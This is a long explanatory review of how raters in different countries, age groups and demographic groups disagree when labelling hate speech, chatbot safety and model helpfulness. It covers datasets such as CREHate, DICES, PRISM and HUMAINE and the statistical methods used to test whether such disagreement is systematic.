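Small differences in average scores do not show how often two countries would label the same item differently. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* with a dataset called CREHate. They had 1,061 people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States label 1,580 English posts. For each post, five people in each country chose hate or not hate after reading a definition and examples, and the majority decided the country's label.

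All five countries gave the same label to 56.2% of the posts. On another 25.5%, one country differed from the other four. Pairs of countries agreed on an average of 78.8% of posts, ranging from 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7% for Australia and Britain.

The majority vote of five people is a noisy measure of national opinion. If 60% of people in a country would call a post hate speech, a random group of five would reach the opposite verdict 32% of the time. Two countries with the same opinion could therefore receive different labels. To estimate how often this happens, Lee and colleagues drew two random groups of five from each post's 25 labels, ignoring nationality, took a majority vote in each group and checked whether the votes matched. They repeated this 100,000 times.

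The random groups agreed on 81% of posts on average, only about two percentage points more than the average pair of countries. Most of the disagreement between national labels would therefore also have appeared between mixed groups of the same size. Still, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, because the random results had a standard deviation of only 0.8 points across repetitions. Australia and Britain agreed more often than the random groups, while Singapore and South Africa agreed seven points less often.

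It is difficult to say how much of Singapore's difference is cultural. The two pairs with the lowest agreement both included Singapore, but Lee and colleagues recruited Singaporeans through a platform they used in no other country. People in Singapore also agreed with one another less than people in the other four countries did, so their majority label was the least reliable, which alone would lower agreement with the other countries. Countries further apart on an index of cultural distance did tend to agree less (a correlation of −0.66), but this result rests on only ten pairs drawn from the same five countries.

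Agreement between countries also varied with the source of the posts. Lee and colleagues took 980 posts from an older dataset that draws mainly on American sources, and collected the other 600 from Australian, British, Singaporean and South African discussions. National labels matched on 80.5% of the older posts and 76.2% of the newer ones. The rate was lowest for posts from Australia, at 72.9%. A test built mostly from American material could therefore make raters in different countries look more alike than they are.

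Majorities in Australia, Britain and South Africa labelled a comment with a slur for Aboriginal Australians as hate, but majorities in Singapore and the United States did not. Local knowledge could explain that split. Australians and Britons also labelled a complaint about the attitude of Malays as hate, while Singaporeans, who live alongside a large Malay community, did not. With five raters per country, though, one changed vote could have reversed some of these labels.

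Lee and colleagues then examined 400 of the 692 posts on which countries differed. They attributed 44.3% of the causes to ambiguity and 37.5% to subjectivity. Sarcasm was the most common specific cause, followed by raters' opinions on divisive issues. Two researchers assigned these causes from their own reading of the posts, without explanations from the raters, and initially agreed only moderately. The results still suggest that many national differences begin with how people interpret a post, before any difference in values affects their judgment.

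Automated classifiers may match some countries' judgments better than others'. Lee and colleagues found that a late-2023 version of GPT-4 matched the American labels on 80.6% of posts and the Singaporean labels on 74.7%. Telling the model which country to consider made almost no difference. By contrast, Davani and colleagues found that scores from Perspective API, a commercial tool for detecting toxic comments, were closest to those of raters in Latin America and the Arab region and furthest from those of raters in Oceania and the Sinosphere. These systems are old, and newer ones may behave differently, but a team that replaces human raters with a classifier still needs to check whose judgments the classifier reproduces.

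### Conversations with chatbots

The comparisons so far concern things that people post online. For chatbots, one of the most detailed datasets is DICES-990, which Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) introduced in *DICES Dataset*. It contains 990 conversations in which people tried to provoke an early Google chatbot into unsafe answers. The team recruited 93 raters in India and 80 in the United States, and later removed 13 of them for poor work. Each conversation has 60 to 70 ratings on 24 safety questions about topics such as dangerous content, bias, misinformation and political controversy.

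Having this many ratings per conversation makes it possible to compare countries on individual conversations. Suppose that half of the people in a country would call a conversation unsafe. In a random sample of three raters, the share who call it unsafe typically differs from the true share by about 29 percentage points. The typical error is 22 points with five raters and 9 points with 32, which is roughly the number of ratings DICES-990 would have from each country if half came from each.

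Aroyo and colleagues published the Indian and American ratings but did not compare them in their paper. They focused on a smaller dataset, DICES-350, in which 104 reliable raters, all in the United States, judged the same 350 conversations and often disagreed. Just over 60% of the ratings were "safe" and 33% "unsafe". A rating counted as "unsafe" if the rater answered yes to any of 16 questions, so the label covers very different complaints. The majority of raters disagreed with the company's safety experts on 34% of conversations, usually because an expert saw a problem that most raters did not.

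Homan and Taylor (2022), in *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, report significant differences in chatbot safety ratings between geographic regions. They also found differences between the platforms that supplied the raters so, as in Singapore, an apparent difference between two countries may partly come from how the raters were recruited.

Ajayi, Arcan and Buitelaar (2025) had three people in Nigeria and three in India relabel an English dataset of dialogues that Western raters had labelled for safety, and give reasons for their labels. The reasons could help separate differences in values from misunderstandings, but three people per country are too few to represent Nigeria or India.

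| Study | Material | Where the raters lived | Ratings per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 66 kinds of content, described in scenarios | 8 countries | About 100 per country |
| Davani and colleagues | 4,554 English comments | 21 countries in 8 regions | At least 3 per region |
| Lee and colleagues | 1,580 English posts | 5 countries | 5 per country |
| Aroyo and colleagues (DICES-990) | 990 chatbot conversations | India and the US | 60 to 70 in total |
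| Ajayi and colleagues | Dialogues from an older safety dataset | Nigeria and India | 3 per country |

The studies in the table that cover many countries have few ratings per item or use general scenarios, and the one with many ratings per conversation covers only two countries. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, found only eight safety datasets that report both the demographics and the geographic background of raters. In its own analysis, raters' cultural background was associated with their safety ratings.

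The age of the material limits how well these figures can predict judgments of current AI. A hateful post is written by a person for an audience, and raters judge what that person meant. A chatbot's answer can be polite and still be harmful because it gives someone dangerous instructions, takes sides in a political dispute or flatters a user into a bad decision. Recent systems also carry out long tasks on a user's behalf, which none of the studies in the table covers. Countries disagreed about 21% of the posts in CREHate, but that rate may not hold for a modern assistant's answers. The sources of disagreement, such as sarcasm, local references and attitudes to sex and drugs, are more likely to carry over than the rates.

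### Where countries agree and where they split

Raters in different countries agree most about the worst and the mildest content. Jiang and colleagues found consensus on the severity of child exploitation and of killing people. Clickbait ranked as the least severe kind of content in six countries and the second least severe in Egypt and Vietnam, and commercial spam and intellectual property violations were among the ten least severe kinds in every country. Raters disagreed most about content in the middle of the ranking.

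Part of this pattern follows from how ranks work. If a kind of content has an average rank of 3 across eight countries, no country can place it lower than 17th, even if all the others put it first. A kind with an average rank of 33 could be 33rd everywhere, or first in some countries and last in others. But the arithmetic does not force any kind of content to have an average rank near the top or bottom. The eight countries did not each choose a different kind as the worst, although they could have.

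Countries also agree on some harms ranked between the extremes. Financial harm, which includes fraud and violations of privacy, has a median rank between 15 and 22 in every country. A global score for a chatbot's willingness to help with scams may therefore be safer to report than one for how it handles drugs or sex.

Countries disagreed most consistently about drugs. Of the 66 kinds of harmful content, marijuana sales varied most in rank, with raters in Vietnam and Indonesia judging them more severe and raters in Brazil and the United States less severe. Egyptians were stricter than others about sexually explicit language and sexual solicitation, but more lenient about firearm sales. Brazilians and Americans judged images of mutilated people more severely than Egyptians did. Countries also disagreed about voter fraud, propaganda by criminal groups and the promotion of eating disorders.

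Countries agreed about child exploitation imagery, but sexualised content about minors, a separate category in the survey, had one of the two widest gaps in rank. A team therefore cannot tell from a label as broad as "child safety" whether raters in different countries will agree. For hate speech and offensive comments, agreement can depend as much on the wording as on the subject. Lee and colleagues found that countries split over jokes and sarcasm, swearing, and remarks that make sense only to people who know the local politics.

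Disagreement also does not show which standard a company should apply. Jiang and colleagues note that American respondents ranked some eating disorder content low, and suggest that people who don't know the consequences of anorexia may see only a picture of someone thin. In such a case, a doctor's judgment may be a better guide than any country's median.

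## How rankings of helpful models change with the raters

To learn which of several models people find most helpful, developers usually ask raters to compare the models, then rank the models from those comparisons. Harm ratings differ between countries partly because some raters are stricter overall, but general strictness can't change the order of models in a comparison. Rankings can still differ because people like different answers or ask the models different things, or because a sample is too small to rank the models reliably.

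### Raters from 75 countries

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes PRISM, a widely used dataset of 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people born in 75 countries and 21 language models. The dataset is from late 2023, and its models are now obsolete. In each conversation, the participant wrote an opening prompt, read answers from up to four models and rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a score from 1 to 100 but did not show the number. Participants had two conversations about anything they liked, two about their values and two about something controversial.

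To rank the models, Kirk and colleagues treated any two answers to the same opening prompt as a battle. The higher-rated answer won, but a gap of less than about five points counted as a tie. They then used a method inspired by PageRank, Google's original way of ranking web pages. A walker starts on one model, repeatedly picks another at random, and moves to it with a probability equal to the share of battles that model won against the current one. A model's score is the share of time the walker spends on it in the long run. If there are only two models and one wins 60% of the battles, the walker spends 60% of the time on that model.

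The models' ranking depended on where the participants came from. Compared with the ranking for the whole sample, Meta's Llama 7B fell seven places in Asia, Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa, and Google's PaLM 2 fell four in the United States. These shifts are among the largest, so a typical model probably moved less.

Chance may also explain much of the movement. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, the scores varied a lot and no model clearly stood out in the top ten. About 600 of the 1,500 participants were in the British and American samples, which left about 900 for all other regions. A ranking for Africa or Asia is therefore based on a few hundred people at most, and may not be much steadier than one from a random 100. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026), a study of the same participants' survey answers, describes the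 African participants as coming from a single country, so it would be a mistake to read Mistral's rise as an African preference.

Kirk and colleagues also tested what happens when a small panel chooses one model for everybody. They drew panels from the American sample, had each pick the model it rated highest on average, and checked how other participants had rated that model. Panels of 10 were more likely than panels of 100 to pick a model that the rest of the sample liked less. Panels of 100 men tended to make worse choices for the whole American sample than panels of 100 drawn from all of it. With panels of 100 white people, the sample's overall average was slightly better than with representative panels, which hid a worse result for participants who were not white.

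Participants in the American sample rated the most popular model highest only 45% of the time when it appeared beside three randomly chosen other models. The figure would have been 25% if all models had been equally popular. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model should be expected to satisfy everyone.

Some of the other 55% is noise, though. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, brought back 530 of the same people in 2025 and had them rate and rank four models after talking to them. People ranked their highest-rated model first in only 68.8% of trials. If a person's ratings and rankings can differ within a few minutes, a model can't win every vote even among people with the same tastes.

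### Different people ask different things

PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so a model could do badly in a region because people there asked about subjects it handled poorly. In an invented example, model K beats model L in 70% of comparisons on programming questions and loses 70% of those on personal advice, in both country A and country B. In A, 80% of the questions are about programming and the rest are about personal advice, so K wins 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62% of all comparisons. In B, only 20% are about programming, and K wins 38%. The two countries rank the models in opposite orders even though their people would agree about every answer.

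In PRISM, the topics people asked about varied with their demographics. Kirk and colleagues sorted most of the opening prompts into 22 topics and tested whether age, gender, birth region, ethnicity and religion predicted a person's choice of topic. About 11% of these relationships were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Americans asked about abortion more often than people from any other region, and older participants asked more about elections and travel.

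Topic also affected the ranking. Zephyr 7B, a small open model, did well in conversations about controversial matters but not in those without a set theme, and the opposite was true of Anthropic's Claude 2. Kirk and colleagues therefore based their rankings on 6,669 conversations, with equal numbers of the three conversation types from each participant. The subjects within each type can still differ, since people in different countries may find different things controversial.

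Topic doesn't fully explain the differences in preferences, however. Kirk and colleagues found groups of nearly identical prompts from different people, such as "Does God exist?", which seven religious and seven irreligious participants had asked. Participants' preferences still differed when they asked nearly the same question.

National leaderboards have this problem too. The French government's compar:IA, a public website similar to Chatbot Arena, publishes a Bradley-Terry ranking. It had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026, according to Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*. The ranking may not reflect French taste in general, even though about 89% of the prompts are in French. 32% of the prompts fall under science, technology or education, perhaps because many schools and universities use the site. Termignon and colleagues expected a national digital-skills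 course to bring in more than 1.5 million students during 2026. If those students ask mostly about homework, the ranking could change even if French people's preferences stay the same.

Termignon and colleagues warn that prompts, users and self-selection all influence the models' positions in the ranking. Visitors can also choose which models to compare, and *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) reports that pairs chosen this way supplied 19% of the site's decisive votes in its data. Any of these factors could explain a difference between the French ranking and an American one, and the same caution applies to rankings of Arena votes by language.

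### Age, ethnicity and politics in two countries

HUMAINE is much larger than PRISM but covers only the United Kingdom and the United States. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 people to compare 28 models. They defined 22 strata: three age groups and four ethnic groups in each country, plus three political affiliations in the United States and five in the United Kingdom. Each participant chose a subject and sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns, then picked a winner or declared a tie on four particular qualities and overall.

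A participant belongs to several groups at once, so a young Asian Democrat's vote could reflect age, ethnicity or politics. To separate these influences, Petrova and colleagues extended the Bradley-Terry model. Each language model has a baseline skill θ, plus an adjustment for every age, ethnic and political group. For a particular rater, u is the sum of the adjustments for that rater's groups. The advantage of model K over model L is

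a = (θ_K − θ_L) + (u_K − u_L) / √3.

Dividing by √3 keeps the three adjustments together on the same scale as one. The chances of the three outcomes are then

K wins: eᵃ / Z, tie: ν / Z, L wins: e⁻ᵃ / Z, with Z = eᵃ + ν + e⁻ᵃ.

The number ν is larger for questions where raters often declare a tie. Petrova and colleagues estimate everything together with partial pooling, which pulls uncertain group adjustments towards zero. They then weight the adjustments by each group's share of the census population.

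In the invented example below, K has a baseline lead of 0.5. The age adjustments, after division by √3, add 0.4 to that lead among the youngest raters and 0.1 among the middle group, and subtract 0.5 among the oldest. The groups make up 30%, 30% and 40% of the population, and ν is 0.22.

| Raters | Advantage of K | K wins | Tie | L wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 34 | 0.90 | 80% | 7% | 13% |
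| 35 to 54 | 0.60 | 70% | 9% | 21% |
| 55 and over | 0.00 | 45% | 10% | 45% |
| Population | 0.45 | 65% | 9% | 26% |

K leads comfortably in the population, but the oldest raters have no preference between the two models.

In the real data, rankings varied more with raters' age than with their politics or ethnicity. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. But Americans aged 18 to 34 ranked Mistral's Magistral Medium first, and Britons of that age ranked it second. Among people aged 55 and over, Magistral Medium ranked fifth in the United States and tenth in Britain. Many models in the lower part of the ranking had nearly equal scores, so a small change in votes could move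 them several places. This inflates all three averages, but it doesn't obviously explain why the average for age is the largest.

Differences in topic could explain part of the age gap. Each vote was fair because both models in a comparison received the same messages, but older and younger people may have brought different subjects, and the statistical model has no term for topic.

HUMAINE also can't show whether age matters more than country, because country was not one of the three characteristics that Petrova and colleagues compared. In the example they picked to illustrate the effect of age, Magistral's ranks among older Americans and older Britons were five places apart, while its ranks among younger and older Americans were only four apart. This is a reason for caution, although the example covers only one model. They also acknowledge that a study of two Western, English-speaking countries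 provides little evidence about the rest of the world.

A model's rank could depend as much on the question raters answered as on who the raters were. Magistral ranked second for how smoothly it kept up a conversation but twelfth for trust, ethics and safety. Raters called 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety a tie, compared with 10% when choosing an overall winner. Most participants were looking for information, often about health, sport or technology, and a model seldom has the chance to behave dangerously in such conversations. Petrova and colleagues recommend testing safety with special scenarios. A high place on a general leaderboard is therefore poor evidence that people in any country find a model harmless.

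All three authors work for Prolific, the company they used to recruit participants. Prolific makes money by supplying research participants, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that developers need carefully selected raters. The data are public, so others can check the analysis.

### The same prompts in five countries

Giving everyone prompts from the same set removes the topic problem. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues used the polling firm YouGov to survey nationally representative samples of 3,000 people each in Brazil, France, India, Italy and the United States. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for productivity tips or a wedding toast, and chose the best of four answers. One was the default answer of Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, where most of the team worked. The other three expressed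 contrasting values.

Most of the contrasts followed two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational values, and the other from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values.

Zhang and colleagues placed each person on both dimensions based on the answers they chose. Positions varied widely within every country, but the five countries' distributions looked much alike. The two dimensions separate countries well in surveys about God, abortion or national pride, but they did not explain differences between countries in the choice of a wedding toast.

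That result leaves out every choice of the default answer, and here the countries differed a great deal.

| Country | Share of choices that went to the default answer |
|---|---|
| United States | 61% |
| Italy | 53% |
| France | 51% |
| Brazil | 45% |
| India | 35% |

Each country has tens of thousands of choices, so sampling error can't explain these gaps. The gaps matter for leaderboards because a model that wins 61% of votes in one country and 35% in another would have a very different lead in each. They also weaken the finding that countries are alike, since the comparison of values covers only 39% of American choices but 65% of Indian ones.

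The reason for the gaps is unclear. Indian participants may have liked the default answers less. But the team wrote the prompts and answers in English and had them translated, and half of the Indian participants read them in Hindi, so some answers may have become less appealing in translation. Careless answering would also push the share towards the 25% expected from random picks, and India's share is the closest to 25%.

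Zhang and colleagues identified another reason rankings can make people look more alike than they are. They tested 21 models on the same prompts and found that nearly all the English answers leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values, a combination that matched only 41% of the participants' preferences. If every model on a leaderboard leans the same way, a rater who prefers a more traditional answer cannot vote for one. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the figure may have changed.

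To address this, they asked one model for four answers that represent diverse values, and used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid raters in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can study disagreement about a single prompt. This is rarely possible in PRISM, where each prompt has one rater.

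*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) tested answers that do differ by national values. The team trained versions of a Llama model on artificial preferences derived from national surveys, then showed pairs of answers to 176 people in Brazil, India and Japan. Participants judged the specially trained models' answers more typical of their country's values. This shows that people can recognise such differences, but they might not vote for the answers that reflect their country's values. The study asked which answer was more typical of the country, not which one the person preferred, and the team had selected the 36 prompts on which the two models' scores differed most.

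### Tastes that people share

The follow-up to PRISM suggests that people in many countries also have much in common. Its 530 participants, from 52 countries, compared four models without knowing which was which. The first was a standard Llama model. The second had extra training on the pooled PRISM ratings, and the third had training that also adapted it to the individual participant. The fourth received a written description of the participant.

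On a scale of 0 to 100, participants rated the model with pooled training 4.3 points above the standard one. Adapting it to the individual added only another 1.5 points, so most of the benefit came from learning what a varied group of people liked. Kirk and colleagues found that this included length, with each additional 100 characters in the first answer raising the odds that a participant would choose it by 57%. The models also ranked in the same order across conversation types, including one about emotional wellbeing that was new to the study. A shared liking for longer answers can produce a stable ranking even among people who disagree about the content. These results combine all participants, so individual countries may still have differed.

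### Country, age and topic

It is hard to tell whether a rater's country affects judgments of helpfulness more than judgments of harm. Davani and colleagues attributed 2.9% of the variation in offensiveness scores to country, but the preference studies report rank changes and vote shares, which can't be compared directly with that figure.

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a direct comparison because the same people judged both qualities. In the study, 1,095 people in Germany and the United States rated answers from a common set of 1,761 for helpfulness, toxicity and three other qualities. Raters aged 51 to 60 found the answers 40.6% less helpful than younger raters did, a figure that normally refers to odds in this kind of regression. Age had no significant effect on toxicity ratings, but men rated the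 answers significantly less toxic than women did. The regression also included country, but the main results cover only gender, age, politics and ethnicity.

All the raters rated answers from the same pool, so different choices of topic can't explain the age effect. This supports the finding from HUMAINE, but the evidence is still narrow because each person rated only five answers, all to prompts related to gender and from a small model without safety training.

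Age is less predictive of what people say they want from an AI. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed the instructions that PRISM participants wrote for an ideal AI. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. Gender, education and cultural region predicted the requests most consistently, while age predicted them only occasionally. Latin Americans were 13 percentage points less likely than the comparison group to ask for truthfulness, and people with graduate degrees were 11 points more likely. But participants wrote only a few sentences and may have left out things they took for granted.

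For everyday requests, the evidence for differences by age is stronger than for differences by country, mainly because HUMAINE had far more raters per group than any regional ranking in PRISM. Topic should get at least as much attention as age or country, since it can reverse a ranking even when raters have identical tastes. A team choosing a model for recipes and homework has less reason to expect national differences than one choosing a model to discuss abortion or religion, subjects that overlap with the disputes found in harm ratings. Both teams should check that their raters include older people.

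## Testing whether the disagreement is systematic

Two groups of raters rarely give the same average, even when people are assigned to them at random. Before a team treats a gap between countries as a national difference, it has to check that new raters from the same countries would probably show the same gap. It also has to rule out other explanations: one country may have had older raters or worse items, or its people may prefer higher numbers.

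### Designing the study

Testing for systematic disagreement depends largely on how items are assigned to raters before rating begins. The safest choice is a crossed design, in which every group rates the same items. In a nested design, each group rates its own items, so a high average could mean strict raters or bad items, and no later analysis can fully separate the two. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo compared the designs of eight safety datasets. CulturalFrames, a dataset of AI-generated images, is nested, because raters from each culture judged their own set of images for stereotypes. PRISM has a related weakness, since only the person who had each conversation rated it. An unusual rating could therefore reflect the conversation or the rater's momentary whim.

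Each rater should also score several items that other people have scored. A single 5 could come from a strict rater, a harmful item or a slip. If the same person scores 40 shared items and rates most of them higher than the others do, strictness is the likely reason. Showing a rater some items twice, weeks apart, helps measure noise. A rater who gives an item a 2 in March and a 4 in April has no settled view of it that their country could explain. Chew and colleagues recommend both crossed designs, in which raters score the same items, and repeated judgments, and they expect the extra cost to be modest.

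Age and gender need to be balanced within each country. In *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music*, Spanio and colleagues compared listeners whose average age was 27 in Japan, 34 in Italy and 42 in Argentina. Men made up 29% of the Japanese listeners and about half of those in the other two countries. The main statistical model adjusts for gender and for experience with music and food, but not for age, so an apparent difference between Japan and Argentina could partly be a difference between younger and older people.

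Quotas help, although they are hard to fill. *D3CODE* aimed for at least 15% of participants in each region to be 50 or older, but reached only 10% in sub-Saharan Africa, compared with 26% in Oceania. None of the eight datasets that Saakyan and colleagues compared balanced its raters by cultural background, ethnicity, age and gender together.

### Dividing up the variation

Once the ratings are in, an analyst can measure how much of their spread lies between groups. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the law of total variance divides it exactly:

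total variance = variance of the group means + average variance within groups,

or, for a rating Y from a rater in group G,

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | G]) + E[Var(Y | G)].

Larger groups count for more in both terms. In the earlier invented example, 100 raters in country A had a median of 1 and 100 in country B had a median of 5. Their means are 1.5 and 4.5, and the pooled mean is 3. Each country's mean is 1.5 points from the pooled mean, so the variance between countries is 1.5² = 2.25. The variance within each country is 0.45, so the total is 2.70, and 83% of it lies between the countries. Real shares are usually far smaller, such as the 2.9% for country in the offensiveness ratings from 21 countries.

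If N raters are split into k groups at random, the between-group share of the variance is (k − 1)/(N − 1) on average. A typical comment in *D3CODE* had 24 raters in eight regions, so region would appear to explain about 30% (7/23) of the variance in that comment's ratings even if it had no effect. A large share on a single item therefore means little unless it is compared with the share expected by chance.

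### Shuffling the raters

An analyst can use a permutation test to check whether the differences between countries are larger than chance would likely produce. The analyst calculates a statistic, such as the gap between two countries' average scores, then shuffles the country labels among the raters and recalculates it several thousand times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a gap at least as large as the real one. If it is very small, chance is a poor explanation for the gap.

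With few raters, we can list every shuffle of the country labels. In another invented example, three raters in country A average 1.4, 1.7 and 1.9 over the same 40 items, and three in country B average 2.3, 2.6 and 2.8. There are 20 ways to choose which three people carry the label A. Only two of these, the true labelling and its reverse, give a gap as large as the observed one, so the p-value is 2/20, or 10%. Every rater in A averages below every rater in B, yet the result misses the usual 5% threshold. No result with three people per country can reach that threshold, however many items they rate. The panels of three Nigerians and three Indians who relabelled chatbot dialogues face this limit. Four people per country would lower the smallest possible p-value to 2/70, or about 3%.

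The shuffle has to reassign country labels between whole raters, keeping each person's ratings together. Shuffling single ratings would treat one strict person's 40 scores as the opinions of 40 people and understate the gaps that chance can produce. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) uses permutation tests for this reason. To hold age constant, a team can shuffle country labels only among raters in the same age group.

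The p-values in *GRASP* are somewhat too low. Prabhakaran and colleagues check whether the real result falls above or below the middle of the shuffled results, then count only the shuffles that are more extreme in that direction. If there were no true difference, a result would therefore pass the 5% threshold about 10% of the time.

Testing many groups creates more false alarms: if no group differs, twenty tests at the 5% level will produce one on average. A common remedy, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, sorts the p-values and sets stricter limits for the smaller ones. With eight tests, the limit is 0.05/8 for the smallest p-value, 2 × 0.05/8 for the second smallest, and so on. The analyst finds the largest p-value that meets its limit and counts it and every smaller one as significant. Prabhakaran and colleagues report results with and without this correction.

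### Building a multilevel model

A multilevel model estimates several sources of disagreement at once. For harm ratings, the basic version is

rating = base + group effect + rater effect + item effect + error.

Suppose the base, which is the average over all groups, raters and items, is 2.0. Suppose also that a rater's group scores 0.3 higher than average, the rater is 0.5 stricter than that group, and the item is 0.9 worse than average. The model adds these to the base and predicts a rating of 3.7. If the rater chooses 3, the error is −0.7.

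The model learns a rater's effect by comparing that person's scores with other people's scores for the same items. It uses partial pooling, so it trusts the comparison more when the person has rated more items. In the simplest case, it keeps this fraction of the rater's observed deviation:

n / (n + error variance ÷ rater variance),

where n is the number of items rated. If the error variance is twice the rater variance, the model keeps 33% of the deviation after one rating, 71% after five and 95% after 40.

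*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) uses this structure for ratings of chatbot conversations, with demographic terms and an effect for each rater and each conversation. According to Prabhakaran and colleagues, it found substantial differences between combinations of ethnicity and gender, but not by either alone. A model with separate terms for ethnicity and gender would have missed these differences because such a model gives gender the same effect in every ethnic group. Country and age may need a combined term for the same reason.

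For yes-or-no labels, the effects add up in log-odds instead of points. Saakyan and colleagues fitted such a model to CREHate, the dataset of English posts labelled in five countries. They estimate that a typical rater has a 40% chance of calling a typical post hateful. The chance rises to 58% for a rater one standard deviation stricter and to 84% for a post one standard deviation more hateful, so differences between posts affect the label much more than differences between raters.

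### What eight safety datasets show

Saakyan and colleagues searched 1,062 candidate records and found only eight datasets that described their raters in enough detail to qualify. For each dataset, they began with a model containing rater and item effects and a few details specific to that dataset. They then added age, gender and, where available, ethnicity. Finally, they added each rater's cultural zone, a group of countries with similar positions on the Inglehart-Welzel map of survey values. They used a likelihood ratio test on the last two models to check whether cultural zone improved the fit by more than chance would.

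It did so in six of the eight datasets. The last column shows the share of the remaining variance between raters that cultural zone accounted for.

| Dataset | What people rated | p-value for adding cultural zone | Change in variance between raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| CulturalFrames | AI-generated images | below 0.001 | −18.5% |
| DICES-990 | Chatbot conversations | 0.005 | −6.5% |
| *D3CODE* | Social media comments | below 0.001 | −4.8% |
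| Eight-country severity survey | Kinds of harmful content | below 0.001 | −3.2% |
| NLPositionality | Possible hate speech | 0.271 | −2.1% |
| CREHate | Social media posts | 0.008 | −1.1% |
| PRISM | Chatbot conversations | 0.012 | −1.1% |
| DIVE | AI-generated images | 0.581 | +0.3% |

The average reduction is about 4.6%. For example, if two equally large zones accounted for 4.6% of the variance in raters' strictness, their averages would be 0.43 standard deviations apart. If strictness follows a bell curve, a random rater from the stricter zone would be stricter than a random rater from the other 62% of the time, compared with 50% if the zones did not differ.

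An effect of this size can still be statistically significant. With 500 raters per zone, the gap would be about seven times its standard error, which practically rules out chance. With 20 per zone, the same gap would be only 1.4 times its standard error, and a test would probably miss it. A very low p-value may therefore reflect the number of raters more than how far apart the cultures are.

Even the 4.6% average may be too high. The largest reduction comes from CulturalFrames, the nested dataset, where raters in different zones saw different images, so the images may account for some of the apparent effect of culture. Without this dataset, the average falls to 2.7%. But 97% of the raters in NLPositionality came from one zone, so the lack of an effect there is weak evidence that none exists.

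The results also depend on how the analyst assigns raters to groups. In DIVE, whose raters lived in Britain and the United States, cultural zone improved on the basic model when it was based on country of birth (p = 0.003) but not when it was based on nationality (p = 0.344). Saakyan and colleagues prefer country of birth, partly because people with several nationalities may report whichever one earns them more on rating platforms. The advantage of using country of birth disappeared once the model included ethnicity, age and gender. When coarser cultural quadrants replaced zones, culture improved on demographics in five datasets instead of six, and PRISM no longer showed any sign of an effect (p = 0.942). A team that tries several groupings and reports the best one will find an effect of culture more often than it should.

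Only *D3CODE* gave evidence that age or gender had different effects in different zones. It also has the most ratings of the eight datasets and is the only one that recruited for a balance of age and gender within zones, so the others may have been too small or too unbalanced to show such differences.

### When groups reverse the order of items

The models so far give each group a single effect, which moves its ratings up or down by the same amount on every item. They can detect a strict country but can't show that two countries object to different things. Here is an invented case with two items:

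| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Country B | 2 | 4 | 3 |

Both countries average 3, and so do both items. The model finds no group effect and no item effect, and treats the whole disagreement as error. To capture it, the model needs a group-by-item term:

rating = base + group effect + rater effect + item effect + group-by-item effect + error.

The new term is +1 for country A on item 1 and country B on item 2, and −1 for the other two combinations. Its variance across all items measures how much the countries disagree beyond differences in how strict they are overall.

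The regressions by Saakyan and colleagues have no such term, so their 4.6% concerns only strictness. They use a separate method to look for individual items that divide cultures.

Estimating a group-by-item effect requires a crossed design and several raters per group on each item. If the error has a standard deviation of 1 point, the gap between two groups' averages on an item has a standard error of 0.82 points with three raters per group and 0.26 with 30. With three raters per group, a real difference of half a point would be too small to distinguish from error. The model can still estimate how common such differences are across thousands of items, even if it can't reliably identify which items they affect.

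### Agreement within and across groups

Some projects look at agreement instead of average scores. Prabhakaran and colleagues define the group association index as

agreement among members of the group ÷ agreement between members and everyone else.

An index of 1 means that members of a group agree with one another as much as they agree with outsiders. If the index is above 1, they agree more with one another. If it is below 1, they agree more with outsiders, which suggests that the group combines people with different views.

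The numerator is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance). It equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The denominator is a similar measure that compares only raters from different groups. The table gives results for the offensiveness ratings in *D3CODE*.

| Group | Agreement within | Agreement across | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
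| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.142 | 0.104 | 1.36 |
| North America | 0.143 | 0.110 | 1.31 |
| Sinosphere | 0.087 | 0.087 | 1.00 |
| Sinosphere, aged 50 and over | 0.137 | 0.061 | 2.23 |
| One cluster of people with similar moral values | 0.18 | 0.12 | 1.46 |

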